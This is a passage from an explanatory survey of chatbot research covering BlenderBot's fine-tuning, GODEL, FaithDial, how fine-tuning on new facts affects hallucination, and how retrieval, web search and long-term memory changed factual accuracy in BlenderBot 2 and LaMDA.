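| Empathetic Dialogues | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Blended Skill Talk | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The margin of error is 0.2 or 0.3 points, so the model trained on all four datasets was clearly better overall than any of the three models each trained on a single skill. But people did not find the Wizard of Wikipedia model more knowledgeable than the other two single-skill models. Either it had not learned to show knowledge, or people could not notice the difference in a short chat.

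### What BlenderBot gained

The table shows the 2.7B BlenderBot before and after fine-tuning on all four datasets. The last three rows give the percentage of judgments it won in ACUTE-Eval, in which judges compare two whole conversations.

| Measure | Pre-training only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, ConvAI2 | 15.7 | 8.7 |
| Perplexity, Wizard of Wikipedia | 13.7 | 8.8 |
| Perplexity, Empathetic Dialogues | 11.1 | 8.3 |
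| Perplexity, Blended Skill Talk | 14.4 | 10.1 |
| Average perplexity | 13.7 | 9.0 |
| Engagingness against Meena | 53 | 75 |
| Humanness against Meena | 56 | 65 |
| Engagingness against humans | 36 | 49 |

Before fine-tuning, BlenderBot's lead over Meena was not statistically significant. The smallest BlenderBot, with 90M parameters, won 61 per cent of judgments against Meena after fine-tuning, more than the 2.7B model won without it. Fine-tuning also improved prediction on the fine-tuning datasets far more than extra size did, since even the 9.4B model had an average perplexity of 13.0 before fine-tuning.

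Fine-tuning alone was not enough, however. Without the 20-token minimum, the fine-tuned 2.7B model only tied with Meena. The version without fine-tuning, which presumably had the minimum, did little better. BlenderBot gained its large lead only when the developers combined fine-tuning with the minimum.

Fine-tuning also made replies less offensive. Facebook had told the crowdworkers not to use toxic language, and Roller and colleagues used an automatic classifier to check how far the 90M model had learned to avoid it. The classifier flagged 17.8 per cent of the model's replies to Reddit messages as unsafe before fine-tuning and 9.5 per cent after, compared with 18.5 per cent of the real human replies. For replies to ConvAI2 messages, the share fell from 12.1 to 1.6 per cent. The classifier makes mistakes, and the researchers warned that a hostile user could still provoke unsafe replies because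 such models tend to copy their input.

None of these measures counts repetition or false statements. Lower perplexity on the BST tasks means BlenderBot got better at imitating crowdworkers, many of whom were asking strangers about themselves. Roller and colleagues published counts of stock phrases, such as "have any hobbies", only for fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning could have made these phrases either rarer or more common.

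The little evidence on whether fine-tuning improves factual accuracy is not encouraging. BlenderBot answered trivia questions slightly more accurately when Mielke and colleagues removed both the BST fine-tuning and the minimum response length. Because they removed the two together, the result does not show which had lowered accuracy.

### How a model picks up the faults of its examples

Roller and colleagues suspected that BlenderBot's tendency to change the subject came from ConvAI2, and the way researchers collected PersonaChat makes this plausible. Messages were limited to 15 words, each speaker had as few as six turns, and a character usually consisted of several unrelated facts. One sample conversation covers *Game of Thrones*, the ages of one speaker's children, snacks and painting in 12 messages. However, nobody tested BlenderBot without ConvAI2, so the link is unconfirmed.

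Smith and colleagues found clearer evidence of a different fault inherited from training data. They trained a model on ConvAI2, Wizard of Wikipedia and Empathetic Dialogues, but only the ConvAI2 conversations came with character descriptions. When they tested it on Blended Skill Talk, where every conversation has them, the model took 64 per cent of its replies from ConvAI2 and only 11 per cent from Wizard of Wikipedia. It had apparently learned to talk about itself whenever it was given a character description.

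The researchers then added a character and a topic to every training conversation, so the model could no longer use their presence to identify the dataset. The share of replies from ConvAI2 fell to 39 per cent and the share from Wizard of Wikipedia rose to 29 per cent. The content of the conversations had been adequate, but the model had learned when to use it from an accidental difference in format.

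### Why a two-line character made little difference

Roller and colleagues tested whether BlenderBot's two-sentence character descriptions helped by having the fine-tuned model talk to itself with and without them. Judges slightly preferred the version with descriptions, but the difference was not significant. With about 140 judgments, one version needed to win about 60 per cent for the difference to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

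A two-sentence description also leaves out most details about the chatbot. It might include that the chatbot designs video games and has a son who plays football, but not whether it has a dog. When the user mentions a dog, the model can only produce a likely reply, often that it has one too. Roller and colleagues noted that a description would have to be much more detailed to cover all such cases, and doubted that this would be a satisfactory solution. A longer description would also use up more of BlenderBot's 128-token window.

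Even a fact in the description helps only if the model uses it, and Shuster and colleagues later found that BlenderBot sometimes mistook its own identity despite having a full description. The test was also poorly suited to detecting better consistency, because judges chose the speaker they would rather talk to and nobody asked them whether the speaker had stayed in character. Roller and colleagues suggested asking judges this directly.

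### GODEL and training on supplied text

Microsoft's successor to DialoGPT used extra training to teach a different skill, basing replies on text supplied with the conversation. In *GODEL*, Peng, Galley and colleagues (2022) built 220M and 770M versions from T5, a Google model trained on web text. They trained it first on the 147 million Reddit exchanges used for DialoGPT, then on replies paired with relevant outside information. The training formula was DialoGPT's, except that each token's probability depended on this information as well as on the conversation. The model receives both as one long input.

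The data for this stage came from four existing collections. One contained two million examples of conversation that drew on outside knowledge. Two contained questions with passages that helped answer them, some found with Bing. The last contained about 20,000 examples from conversations about practical tasks, with notes on what the user wanted.

#### Results after 50 conversations

Conversations of this kind are expensive to collect, so Peng and colleagues mainly tested how well GODEL could learn a new task from 50 of them. The four tasks were Wizard of Wikipedia, a similar dataset based on web searches called Wizard of the Internet, bookings and local information (MultiWOZ), and a series of questions about a passage (CoQA). For the two Wizard tasks, they gave the models the exact sentences that the human writer had used, so the test measured whether a model could use the right source without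 having to find it.

The table shows average results across the four tasks. BART is a general language model similar to T5. The overlap score, like BLEU, measures how closely the wording of a reply matches that of a human's reply.

| Model | Parameters | BLEU | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 400M | 2.5 | 13.0 |
| DialoGPT | 762M | 5.2 | 23.3 |
| BART | 406M | 9.7 | 37.3 |
| T5 | 220M | 9.1 | 34.8 |
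| T5 | 770M | 12.8 | 44.5 |
| GODEL | 220M | 12.8 | 42.8 |
| GODEL | 770M | 13.5 | 45.8 |

The two chatbots did worst, even though they had been trained on far more conversation than BART or T5. The tasks required them to use supplied information, which they had not learned to do, so the results do not show that they were worse at casual talk. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the overlap between replies and the supplied sentences was 12 out of 100 for DialoGPT, 77 for the 770M GODEL and 79 for T5, the model GODEL was built from. GODEL's extra training therefore did not make it reuse more of the source.

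GODEL's advantage over T5 was large for the 220M-parameter models but small for the 770M ones. It nearly disappeared when Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the 220M models on all the available data, with overlap scores of 48.9 for GODEL and 48.4 for T5. The extra training stage therefore mainly reduced the number of examples a developer needed.

Training on Reddit conversations alone made T5 worse at these tasks. Its overlap score fell from 34.8 to 31.9 after the Reddit stage and rose to 42.8 only after the stage with outside information. Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2022) independently found something similar in *KPT*. T5 fine-tuned on 100 MultiWOZ conversations scored 82 out of 100 for including the required details, but only 75 when it was first trained on ordinary replies. They argued that such training teaches a model to answer from the conversation and ignore other information.

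GODEL scored 82.4 in the same test, barely beating T5. Zhu and colleagues reached 92 with a method that needs no documents. It takes the least predictable words from real conversations and gives them to the model as if they were outside knowledge. Some of these words come from the reply the model must write, but others may come from elsewhere in the conversation, so the model also learns to ignore irrelevant information. In most of their other tests, GODEL did better than T5 but usually worse than this method.

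#### Useful or humanlike?

Peng and colleagues argued that most conversations have a purpose, so evaluators should judge whether a reply is useful as well as whether it sounds human. They had crowdworkers compare GODEL's replies with T5's on each quality separately. The crowdworkers found GODEL more useful in 48 per cent of comparisons and T5 in 30 per cent. They found GODEL more humanlike in 41 per cent and T5 in 22 per cent. The rest were ties. Human judges did not compare GODEL with BlenderBot.

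The researchers found that judges agreed more about usefulness than about humanlikeness, with scores of 0.26 and 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores are low, and for Wizard of Wikipedia the judges agreed more about humanlikeness. GODEL also led by about 18 points on both usefulness and humanlikeness, so this experiment gives little evidence that the two qualities conflict. The distinction still matters because BlenderBot's main tests covered only engagingness and humanness, and a reply can be engaging and humanlike without being useful.

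One published example shows that the models still needed much improvement after training. A user who had been asking about restaurants asked how many tornadoes had recently hit the town of Earlsboro. According to the supplied text, it may have been hit by three in three days. The 770M GODEL answered "Three tornadoes in three days", which is close but leaves out the uncertainty. BlenderBot replied that it wasn't sure, but that there had been a lot of earthquakes. A larger version of GODEL, built on a different model, replied, "Just one, but it was violent", which doesn't match the supplied text.

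### Rewriting the unsupported replies

An audit found that most of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia went beyond the passages the writers had seen, a fault that extra training on the dataset could not remove. For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) paid ten trained crowdworkers to correct the replies in 5,649 of the dataset's conversations.

The workers replaced unsupported statements with information from the passage, in their own words. If the passage did not answer the user's question, they had the chatbot admit this and offer something relevant from the passage. They also removed invented experiences. When one user asked whether the chatbot surfed, it originally replied that it absolutely loved to. In the edited version, it says it can't surf because it is a bot, then describes what surfers do. The workers changed 85 per cent of the chatbot's replies. In a check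 of 500 edited replies, 94 per cent were supported by the passage.

Dziri and colleagues then trained one T5 model on the original conversations and another on the corrected ones, and had people judge 200 replies from each. To see whether the improvement carried over, they also tested the second model on two other datasets, TopicalChat and CMU-DoG, and compared it with models trained on those datasets. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained unsupported statements.

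| Test conversations | Trained on uncorrected data | Trained on FaithDial |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 55.8 | 23.2 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0 | 24.2 |
| TopicalChat | 71.4 | 41.0 |
| CMU-DoG | 68.4 | 48.4 |

This is a large improvement, and it did not reduce quality on the FaithDial conversations. Judges rated only the replies that the passage supported, on a scale of 1 to 4. Their ratings rose from 3.0 to 3.6 for cooperativeness and from 1.7 to 2.3 for engagingness. The benefit was less clear on unfamiliar data. On TopicalChat, cooperativeness fell from 3.5 to 3.1 and engagingness from 2.6 to 2.2, while on CMU-DoG cooperativeness fell slightly and engagingness rose.

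The fine-tuning looked far more successful when measured with an automatic classifier, which flagged unsupported statements in 46.5 per cent of T5's replies before fine-tuning and 4.3 per cent afterwards. People still found them in 23 per cent of the later replies. Dziri and colleagues had trained the classifier on the same corrected conversations, so it had probably learned to recognise their style as well as their accuracy. The same caution applies to DialoGPT's fall from 59 to 6 per cent on this measure.

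Training on the corrected data also helped models handle questions whose answers were not in the passage. People judged 83 per cent of the best FaithDial model's responses to such questions to be appropriate, compared with 33 per cent for a model trained on the original data. The two models also used different training methods, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

### When fine-tuning teaches new facts

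FaithDial's models always had a passage to rely on, whereas the plain BlenderBot was trained to predict Wizard of Wikipedia facts it may never have seen. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how training on unfamiliar facts affects a model.

The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To test which questions the model could already answer, they put each one in ten different prompts and recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers to each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

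The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it began to get more of the test questions wrong. A simple formula accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of all training examples that are known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the examples are unknown and the model learns them all, the formula predicts that accuracy will fall by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy with such a mixture did fall by about that much, from a peak of 43.0 per cent to 38.8 per cent after long training.

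The model was losing access to knowledge it already had, as an extreme case shows more clearly. When Gekhman and colleagues trained it for a long time only on unknown facts, its accuracy on facts it had known well fell to 56 per cent. After equally long training on well-known facts, its accuracy was 98 per cent. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, as did removing the unknown facts from the training data. The developers of Meta's Llama 3 later drew on this research and chose fine-tuning examples that matched what their model already knew.

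The study shows that adding true statements to a model's training data can lead it to make more false ones. It covered only one model and short answers, so it doesn't prove that Wizard of Wikipedia made BlenderBot less accurate.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0 to 61.8 per cent, but it answered only 58.7 per cent of the test questions. The table shows the results for all the test questions, calculated from these figures.

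| Training answers for unknown facts | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answers | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, but about one in six of the right answers was lost too. That trade-off would suit a medical assistant better than a quiz partner. The new labels also prevented the damage from long training, as accuracy on answered questions stayed at 61.8 per cent.

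*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that helps explain why this works. It reports that when fine-tuned models are asked questions they can't answer, they imitate the responses given to unfamiliar questions in their training. They guess confidently if those responses were confident facts, and admit ignorance if the responses did so.

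OpenAI's SimpleQA results for gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini suggest that newer systems can abstain with a smaller loss of correct answers. But these are different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training a model to abstain.

#### Can a model learn new facts without losing old ones?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same problem in newer models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. The smallest model's accuracy on other facts it had known before training peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones.

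Their main remedy, self-distillation, uses an earlier copy of the model as a guide. The researchers first train the model briefly on known facts and save a copy. They then train it on the full set, with an added penalty when its probabilities move away from those of the copy:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × difference from the saved copy

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this method, accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. A simpler remedy was to train only the attention layers. This protected the old facts equally well, but the model learned only about 1 per cent of the new ones.

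Kaplan and colleagues then tried both remedies on 15,000 instruction-tuning examples. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's responses in AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, and how many previously known facts the model still got right. The researchers measured helpfulness earlier in training than factual accuracy.

| Training | Responses preferred (%) | Known facts right (%) |
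|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

Training only the attention layers lowered helpfulness by about three points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation caused no such drop and preserved nearly as many facts.

New facts seem to displace old ones mainly by interfering with similar facts already in the network. Kaplan and colleagues investigated the cause by teaching models invented facts about things with either realistic names or random strings of characters for names. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena was in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the names were random strings, even a million new facts did almost no damage. Gekhman and colleagues had suggested that the model learns a general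 habit of guessing when it lacks the facts, but such a habit should have caused errors in both cases.

This result applies only to facts the model once knew, because Kaplan and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination only if the model had got the question right before fine-tuning. Self-distillation keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, including any tendency to guess answers it never knew.

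## How much do retrieved documents, web search and memory help?

Fine-tuning changes how a chatbot talks, but without retrieval the model still takes its facts from its weights, which are unreliable for rare and recent facts. Retrieval looks up text and gives it to the model before it replies. The text can come from a collection such as Wikipedia, from a web search, or from notes on earlier conversations with the same person. Experiments in 2021 found that retrieval could remove most false statements from replies about Wikipedia topics. It helped less when the chatbot had to decide whether to search, and a model could still misreport a page that contained the right answer.

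### BlenderBot's first attempts

Roller and colleagues tried two kinds of retrieval with BlenderBot in 2020. They called the approach retrieve-and-refine because one model finds a piece of text and another uses it to write the reply.

In one version of BlenderBot, a retrieval model scored the replies that people had written in the training data and picked the one that best fitted the conversation. The program then added this reply to BlenderBot's input. The researchers hoped BlenderBot would borrow some of the livelier wording that people use.

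With ordinary training, the model tended to ignore the retrieved reply. Many replies can suit the same message, so the retrieved one often had little in common with the one the model had to predict. The researchers therefore replaced the retrieved reply with the true one in a set share of the training examples (half, in their tests of the smallest model). Copying from the supplied reply then often gave the right answer, so the model learned to use it. If they had done this every time, the model would probably have learned to copy any reply it was given, even an unsuitable one.

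Retrieve-and-refine clearly improved the 90M BlenderBot when replies had no minimum length. With a 20-token minimum, its lead over the plain model was no longer significant. Among the 2.7B models, retrieve-and-refine won 70 per cent of judgments against Meena on engagingness, while the plain model won 75 per cent. Retrieved sentences and longer replies both seem to have addressed the same problem of dull replies, and setting a minimum length was simpler.

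The other version retrieved text from Wikipedia. A program found candidate passages by matching words, giving more weight to rare ones, and a transformer chose one sentence for BlenderBot to use. A classifier decided at each turn whether to look anything up. The substitution trick was unnecessary here because in training BlenderBot always received the sentence the human writer had used.

The version that retrieved text from Wikipedia was right about Wojciech Zaremba and Amon Tobin, whom the plain model had got wrong. But it won 47 per cent of judgments against human conversations and 61 per cent against Meena, while the plain model won 49 and 75 per cent. Roller and colleagues suggested that the test conversations rarely required detailed knowledge and that the model sometimes used facts unnecessarily or incorrectly. A correct fact would also improve the results only if it made the conversation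 more interesting.

### How a model uses retrieved documents

Later chatbots used two methods that researchers had developed for answering questions. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the first, usually shortened to RAG. It works as follows:

1. The developers split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
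2. When a question arrives, a second network turns it into a list of the same length.
3. The program compares the lists by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. It keeps the passages with the highest totals, usually five or ten, and turns the totals into weights.
4. The model reads the question with each passage separately, and calculates the probabilities of the next token for each.
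5. The program averages these probabilities according to the weights, picks a token, and repeats the last two steps until the answer is complete.

For a chatbot, the conversation takes the place of the question. The probability of a token is then:

p(token) = Σ p(document | conversation) × p(token | conversation, document, reply so far)

Suppose a user asks when Elvis Presley's "Heartbreak Hotel" came out, and the program retrieves two documents with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The first gives the date, so with that document the model assigns "1956" a probability of 0.8. The second is about another song, and with it the probability is only 0.1. The combined probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. If the weights were swapped, it would be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The model would be much less likely to give the right date because the program had ranked the same documents badly.

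When a document makes the correct token more probable, training adjusts the network that represents the question so that similar documents receive more weight. This means nobody has to label the right document. The lists of numbers that represent the passages stay fixed, so all 21 million don't have to be recalculated during training. Developers can update the system's knowledge by replacing the collection of documents, without retraining the model.

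The version above, RAG-Token, can draw on a different document for every token. Lewis and colleagues also tested RAG-Sequence, which relies on one document for a whole answer and then combines the probabilities of complete answers.

Both versions still draw on facts stored in their weights. Using questions that people had typed into Google, Lewis and colleagues found that RAG correctly answered 11.8 per cent of those for which no retrieved document contained the answer. This is useful when the stored facts are correct, but it also means that a model given documents can still answer from its weights instead.

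The second method is Fusion-in-Decoder, which Izacard and Grave (2020) described in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*. The encoder again reads the question with each passage separately. The program then joins the results into one long sequence, and the decoder can attend to any part of it while writing the answer. Fusion-in-Decoder therefore makes a single prediction from all the passages together, whereas RAG averages predictions made from one passage at a time.

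Because the encoder reads each passage separately, its computation grows in proportion to the number of passages. It would grow with the square of that number if the encoder compared every passage with every other. This allowed Izacard and Grave to use 100 passages, and accuracy on TriviaQA rose by 6 per cent as they went from 10 to 100. On the Google questions, a 770-million-parameter model with Wikipedia answered 44.1 per cent correctly, compared with 36.6 per cent for an 11-billion-parameter model without it.

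### Measuring the use of knowledge

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, applied both methods to chat. Chat is harder than answering a question, because the program has to work out from several turns what information would be useful. When they retrieved documents using only the latest message, every measure got worse.

They worked mainly with Wizard of Wikipedia, which records the sentence that each human writer relied on. This allowed them to define Knowledge F1, a measure of how many words a reply shares with that sentence. Precision is the share of the reply's words that appear in the sentence, and recall is the share of the sentence's words that appear in the reply:

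Knowledge F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the sentence is "Heartbreak Hotel was released in 1956" and the chatbot writes, "I really love Heartbreak Hotel, released in 1956." They share five words, which are five of the reply's eight (a precision of 0.625) and five of the sentence's six (a recall of 0.83). Knowledge F1 is therefore 0.71, or 71 on the usual 100-point scale. If the chatbot had given the year as 1999, the score would still be 57. The measure is better at showing whether a reply uses the right information than whether it reports that information correctly.

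Shuster and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BART on the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. Its Knowledge F1 was 17.7 without retrieval and 26.0 with RAG. When they gave it the exact sentence the human had used, it scored 61.2, while the human replies scored 35.9. The model was evidently copying far more of the sentence than a person would, so a very high score doesn't necessarily mean good conversation.

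### How much did retrieval reduce hallucination?

Researchers from the same laboratory then judged 100 replies from each model, in conversations on topics that were not in the training data. They could compare each reply with the human writer's reply and source, and with the retrieved document closest to the model's reply. They marked a reply as a hallucination if any of it was false or mixed up different facts. In the table, FiD-RAG is Fusion-in-Decoder with a retriever already trained by the RAG method. All the models are based on BART, and the last four columns are percentages of replies.

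| Model | Documents | Hallucination | Knowledgeable | Consistent | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 68.2 | 34.1 | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 71.2 |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 77.4 |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5 | 88.7 | 87.0 | 81.9 |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9 | 96.1 | 90.1 | 78.0 |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 81.4 |

FiD-RAG with five documents reduced hallucination from 68.2 to 7.9 per cent. The judges worked in the laboratory that had built the models, and they could probably tell which models used retrieval, since only those came with a retrieved document. But this is unlikely to explain a 60-point difference on a question they could check against Wikipedia.

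In one example, a user named the footballer Thierry Henry as a favourite. BART's reply gave his birth year as 1931 and included the claim that he had played for England's youth teams. With RAG, the reply correctly gave his birth year as 1977 and his nationality as French. FiD-RAG's reply described him as the current manager of Monaco, which was true when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made but was no longer true.

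Engagingness fell from 85.5 to 78.0 per cent. With 100 replies per model, this difference could easily be due to chance, but all five retrieval models in the table scored lower than plain BART. Shuster and colleagues attributed the slight drops to some models relying too heavily on the retrieved text. RAG-Sequence, which hallucinated little, was the least engaging.

#### Why more text can hurt

Increasing the number of documents from 5 to 25 more than doubled FiD-RAG's hallucination rate. Knowledge F1, an automatic score, also fell on familiar topics, from 28.5 with one document to 27.7 with five, 21.2 with 25 and 15.9 with 100. The score with 100 documents was lower than BART's with none.

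One likely reason is that the extra documents are less relevant, and the model can take a name from one and a date from another. RAG-Sequence writes each candidate reply from a single document, and its Knowledge F1 hardly changed between one document and 50. With five documents, it also hallucinated less than RAG-Token, which can switch documents mid-sentence.

This seems to conflict with the question-answering results, where 100 passages were better than 10. Training may explain part of the difference. Izacard and Grave's model got 46.5 per cent of the Google questions right when it was trained and tested with 100 passages, but only 37.8 per cent when it was trained with five and tested with 100. Shuster and colleagues changed the number of documents only after training, so their models may not have learned to handle so much text. The tasks also differ, because a factual question usually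 has one answer, which several passages may repeat, while a chat message can lead to many different facts.

Larger models did not make better use of the documents. With RAG, the 90M BlenderBot had a Knowledge F1 of 23.9 on familiar topics, compared with 20.2 for the 2.7B version. The researchers suggested that the larger model relied on its fluency instead of the retrieved text.

Some remedies for repetition lowered the scores. Blocking phrases that had already appeared in the conversation did so presumably because the model could no longer repeat the names of the things under discussion. Sampling produced lower Knowledge F1 than beam search, which agrees with the earlier finding that random choices make text less accurate.

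### BlenderBot 2 and web search

A stored copy of Wikipedia becomes outdated and leaves out much of what people talk about. Facebook therefore added live web search to BlenderBot 2, using the method from *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021). One model reads the conversation and writes a search query. The program sends the query to Microsoft's Bing and retrieves five pages. A second model reads these pages using the Fusion-in-Decoder method and writes the reply.

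The researchers paid crowdworkers to hold 9,633 conversations so that they would have examples of people searching while they talked. One worker in each pair talked about an assigned interest, and the other could search the web before replying, and did so in 85 per cent of turns. In a sample of the queries, fewer than 9 per cent led to Wikipedia, so a chatbot limited to Wikipedia would miss a lot.

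Komeili and colleagues then had other crowdworkers chat with two versions of BART, one with live search and one without, and label each reply, about 750 per version.

| Version | Knowledgeable (%) | Factually incorrect (%) | Consistent (%) | Engaging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 38.6 | 7.1 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| Web search | 46.5 | 5.3 | 76.1 | 81.4 |

Search improved all four measures, but the drop in factual errors is small enough to be due to chance. The low error rate without search is more surprising, because Shuster and colleagues had found hallucinations in 68 per cent of replies from the same kind of model, also without retrieval. Their judges had a reliable source to check against, while the crowdworkers ticked boxes as they chatted and could easily miss a plausible falsehood. The conversations also differed, so the two rates are not comparable, but the crowdworkers' figures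 are probably too low.

Adding search results raised Knowledge F1 only from 6.8 to 6.9. The metric compares a reply only with the page the human writer used, even though many other pages on the open web could support an equally good reply.

#### Long-term memory

BlenderBot 2 also added a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. In *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) collected Multi-Session Chat, a set of conversations that stop and resume up to four times. The two characters in each conversation stayed the same, and the crowdworkers playing them pretended that hours or days had passed between sessions. Different workers could take over the characters, so they relied on written summaries of what each character had said. A full conversation averaged about 1,600 tokens, more than 12 times what BlenderBot's context window could hold.

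The memory works similarly to the workers' summaries. After each message, a model writes a short note if the message contains anything worth keeping, such as the user's job or a pet's name. In the workers' summaries, 42 per cent of messages needed no note. Before each reply, a retriever searches the notes and gives the most relevant ones to the model that writes the reply.

Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers join a conversation at the fifth session and mark which of the chatbot's messages referred to something from earlier sessions. The table gives the percentage of messages that referred to topics the user had raised, and an overall rating. The last three models were fine-tuned versions of the 2.7B BlenderBot.

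| Model | Referred to user's earlier topics (%) | Overall rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 14.5 | 3.14 |
| Trained on Multi-Session Chat, 128 tokens | 21.8 | 3.29 |
| Same training, 1,024 tokens | 22.5 | 3.47 |
| Same training, with memory notes (RAG) | 33.8 | 3.65 |

Training on suitable conversations accounted for about 7 points of the increase and the notes for about 11. Making the window eight times as long barely changed how often the chatbot referred to the user's topics. With the notes, the chatbot referred to its own earlier topics in about 20 per cent of its messages, no more often than the original BlenderBot. The two models trained without notes did so in 15 to 16 per cent of theirs.

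Memory mattered most when a conversation resumed. For the opening message of the fifth session, perplexity was 10.5 without any history, 7.9 with the earlier conversations and 7.8 with automatically generated notes. Across the whole session, the notes lowered perplexity only from 9.3 to 9.0. People tend to begin by asking about something the other person mentioned last time, and after that the current conversation provides most of the context.

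These results show that the chatbot used its memory more often, but Xu and colleagues did not measure how often a note was wrong or out of date. A summariser can misread a joke or attribute a statement to the wrong speaker, and the mistake then stays in memory for every later conversation.

#### Putting search and memory together

BlenderBot 2 combined web search and memory in one model. The *BlenderBot 2.0* project page on ParlAI, Facebook's platform for dialogue research, compares it with the original BlenderBot in conversations that required knowledge.

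| Version (2.7B) | Factually incorrect (%) | Engaging replies (%) | Overall rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 9.1 | 78.7 | 4.08 |
| BlenderBot 2, using web search | 3.0 | 90.0 | 4.24 |
| BlenderBot 2, choosing for itself | 6.0 | 85.1 | 3.88 |

The model's factual error rate was 3.0 per cent when the researchers had it search the web, but 6.0 per cent when it could choose between searching, consulting its memory and doing neither. With that choice, it also received a lower overall rating than the original BlenderBot. The lower error rate therefore shows the search method at its best, and the higher one is closer to what a user of the complete system would have experienced.

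Performance on memory also fell when the skills were combined. In the multi-session test, a model trained for memory alone gave engaging replies 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent for the combined model and 53.0 per cent for the original BlenderBot.

### LaMDA and BlenderBot 3

Google took a similar approach with LaMDA, Meena's successor. According to *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), people labelled LaMDA's replies for sensibleness, specificity, interest and safety, and for whether outside knowledge supported them. Google then fine-tuned the model to produce replies like those with good labels. In further conversations with crowdworkers, LaMDA learned to query external tools and refine its replies using the results.

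*LaMDA* (2022) reports that making the model larger improved every measure but left it far behind people on safety and groundedness. Groundedness here means the extent to which a reply makes claims that people can check against a known source. Letting the model consult outside tools could improve groundedness significantly. This supports the view that scale alone was a poor remedy for false statements, although a grounded claim can still be false if its source is wrong.

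Meta opened the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the chatbot had claimed Donald Trump won the 2020 presidential election and had repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Such reports feature the worst replies from many conversations, so they don't provide an error rate, but they show that a chatbot with web access could still state a falsehood that a simple search would have corrected.

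### Where search still goes wrong

Lee, Shim and colleagues (2022), in *There is no rose without a thorn*, looked for faults in BlenderBot 2 by talking to it and examining its queries and sources. They published examples but did not count how often each fault occurred. Their findings and the failures that Komeili and colleagues published show that a chatbot can go wrong at every step between the user's message and the reply.

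A chatbot that can search the web may not do so. Asked about the film *Doctor Strange* at the start of a conversation, BlenderBot 2 gave the wrong year without searching. It rarely searched on the first turn, and Lee and colleagues traced this to its training conversations, which usually began with small talk. They also noted that the crowdworkers had no rules about when to search, so whether they searched depended on what they already knew. A model trained on these choices can learn to skip searches it needs.

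A chatbot may also search for the wrong words. In an example from Komeili and colleagues, the user was discussing a music venue called Elsewhere, but the model left the name out of its query and got useless results. BlenderBot 2 also could not open a web address that a user sent, and treated it as ordinary text from which to write a query.

A well-chosen query can still return an inaccurate page. When a user asked which club Lionel Messi played for, BlenderBot 2 searched for "Lionel Messi transfer" and found an article that assumed he would join Inter Miami, which was wrong at the time. The system had no step for checking a page's accuracy or choosing between pages that disagreed. Lee and colleagues encountered few errors of this kind, but suggested giving more weight to recent pages and comparing several sources.

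The most persistent fault is that replies depart from correct sources. When asked for the real name of the professional video game player Faker, BlenderBot 2 wrote suitable queries and found pages containing his name, Lee Sang-hyeok, but did not use it in its reply. It also failed to read information in tables, which are common on Wikipedia. In one of Komeili and colleagues' examples, the model mixed up facts from its sources and named Bruno Mars as a contributor to Cardi B's song "Bodak Yellow", though he had worked with her only on other songs. In other cases, the model had the right information but gave a generic reply.

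#### How often do replies depart from the source?

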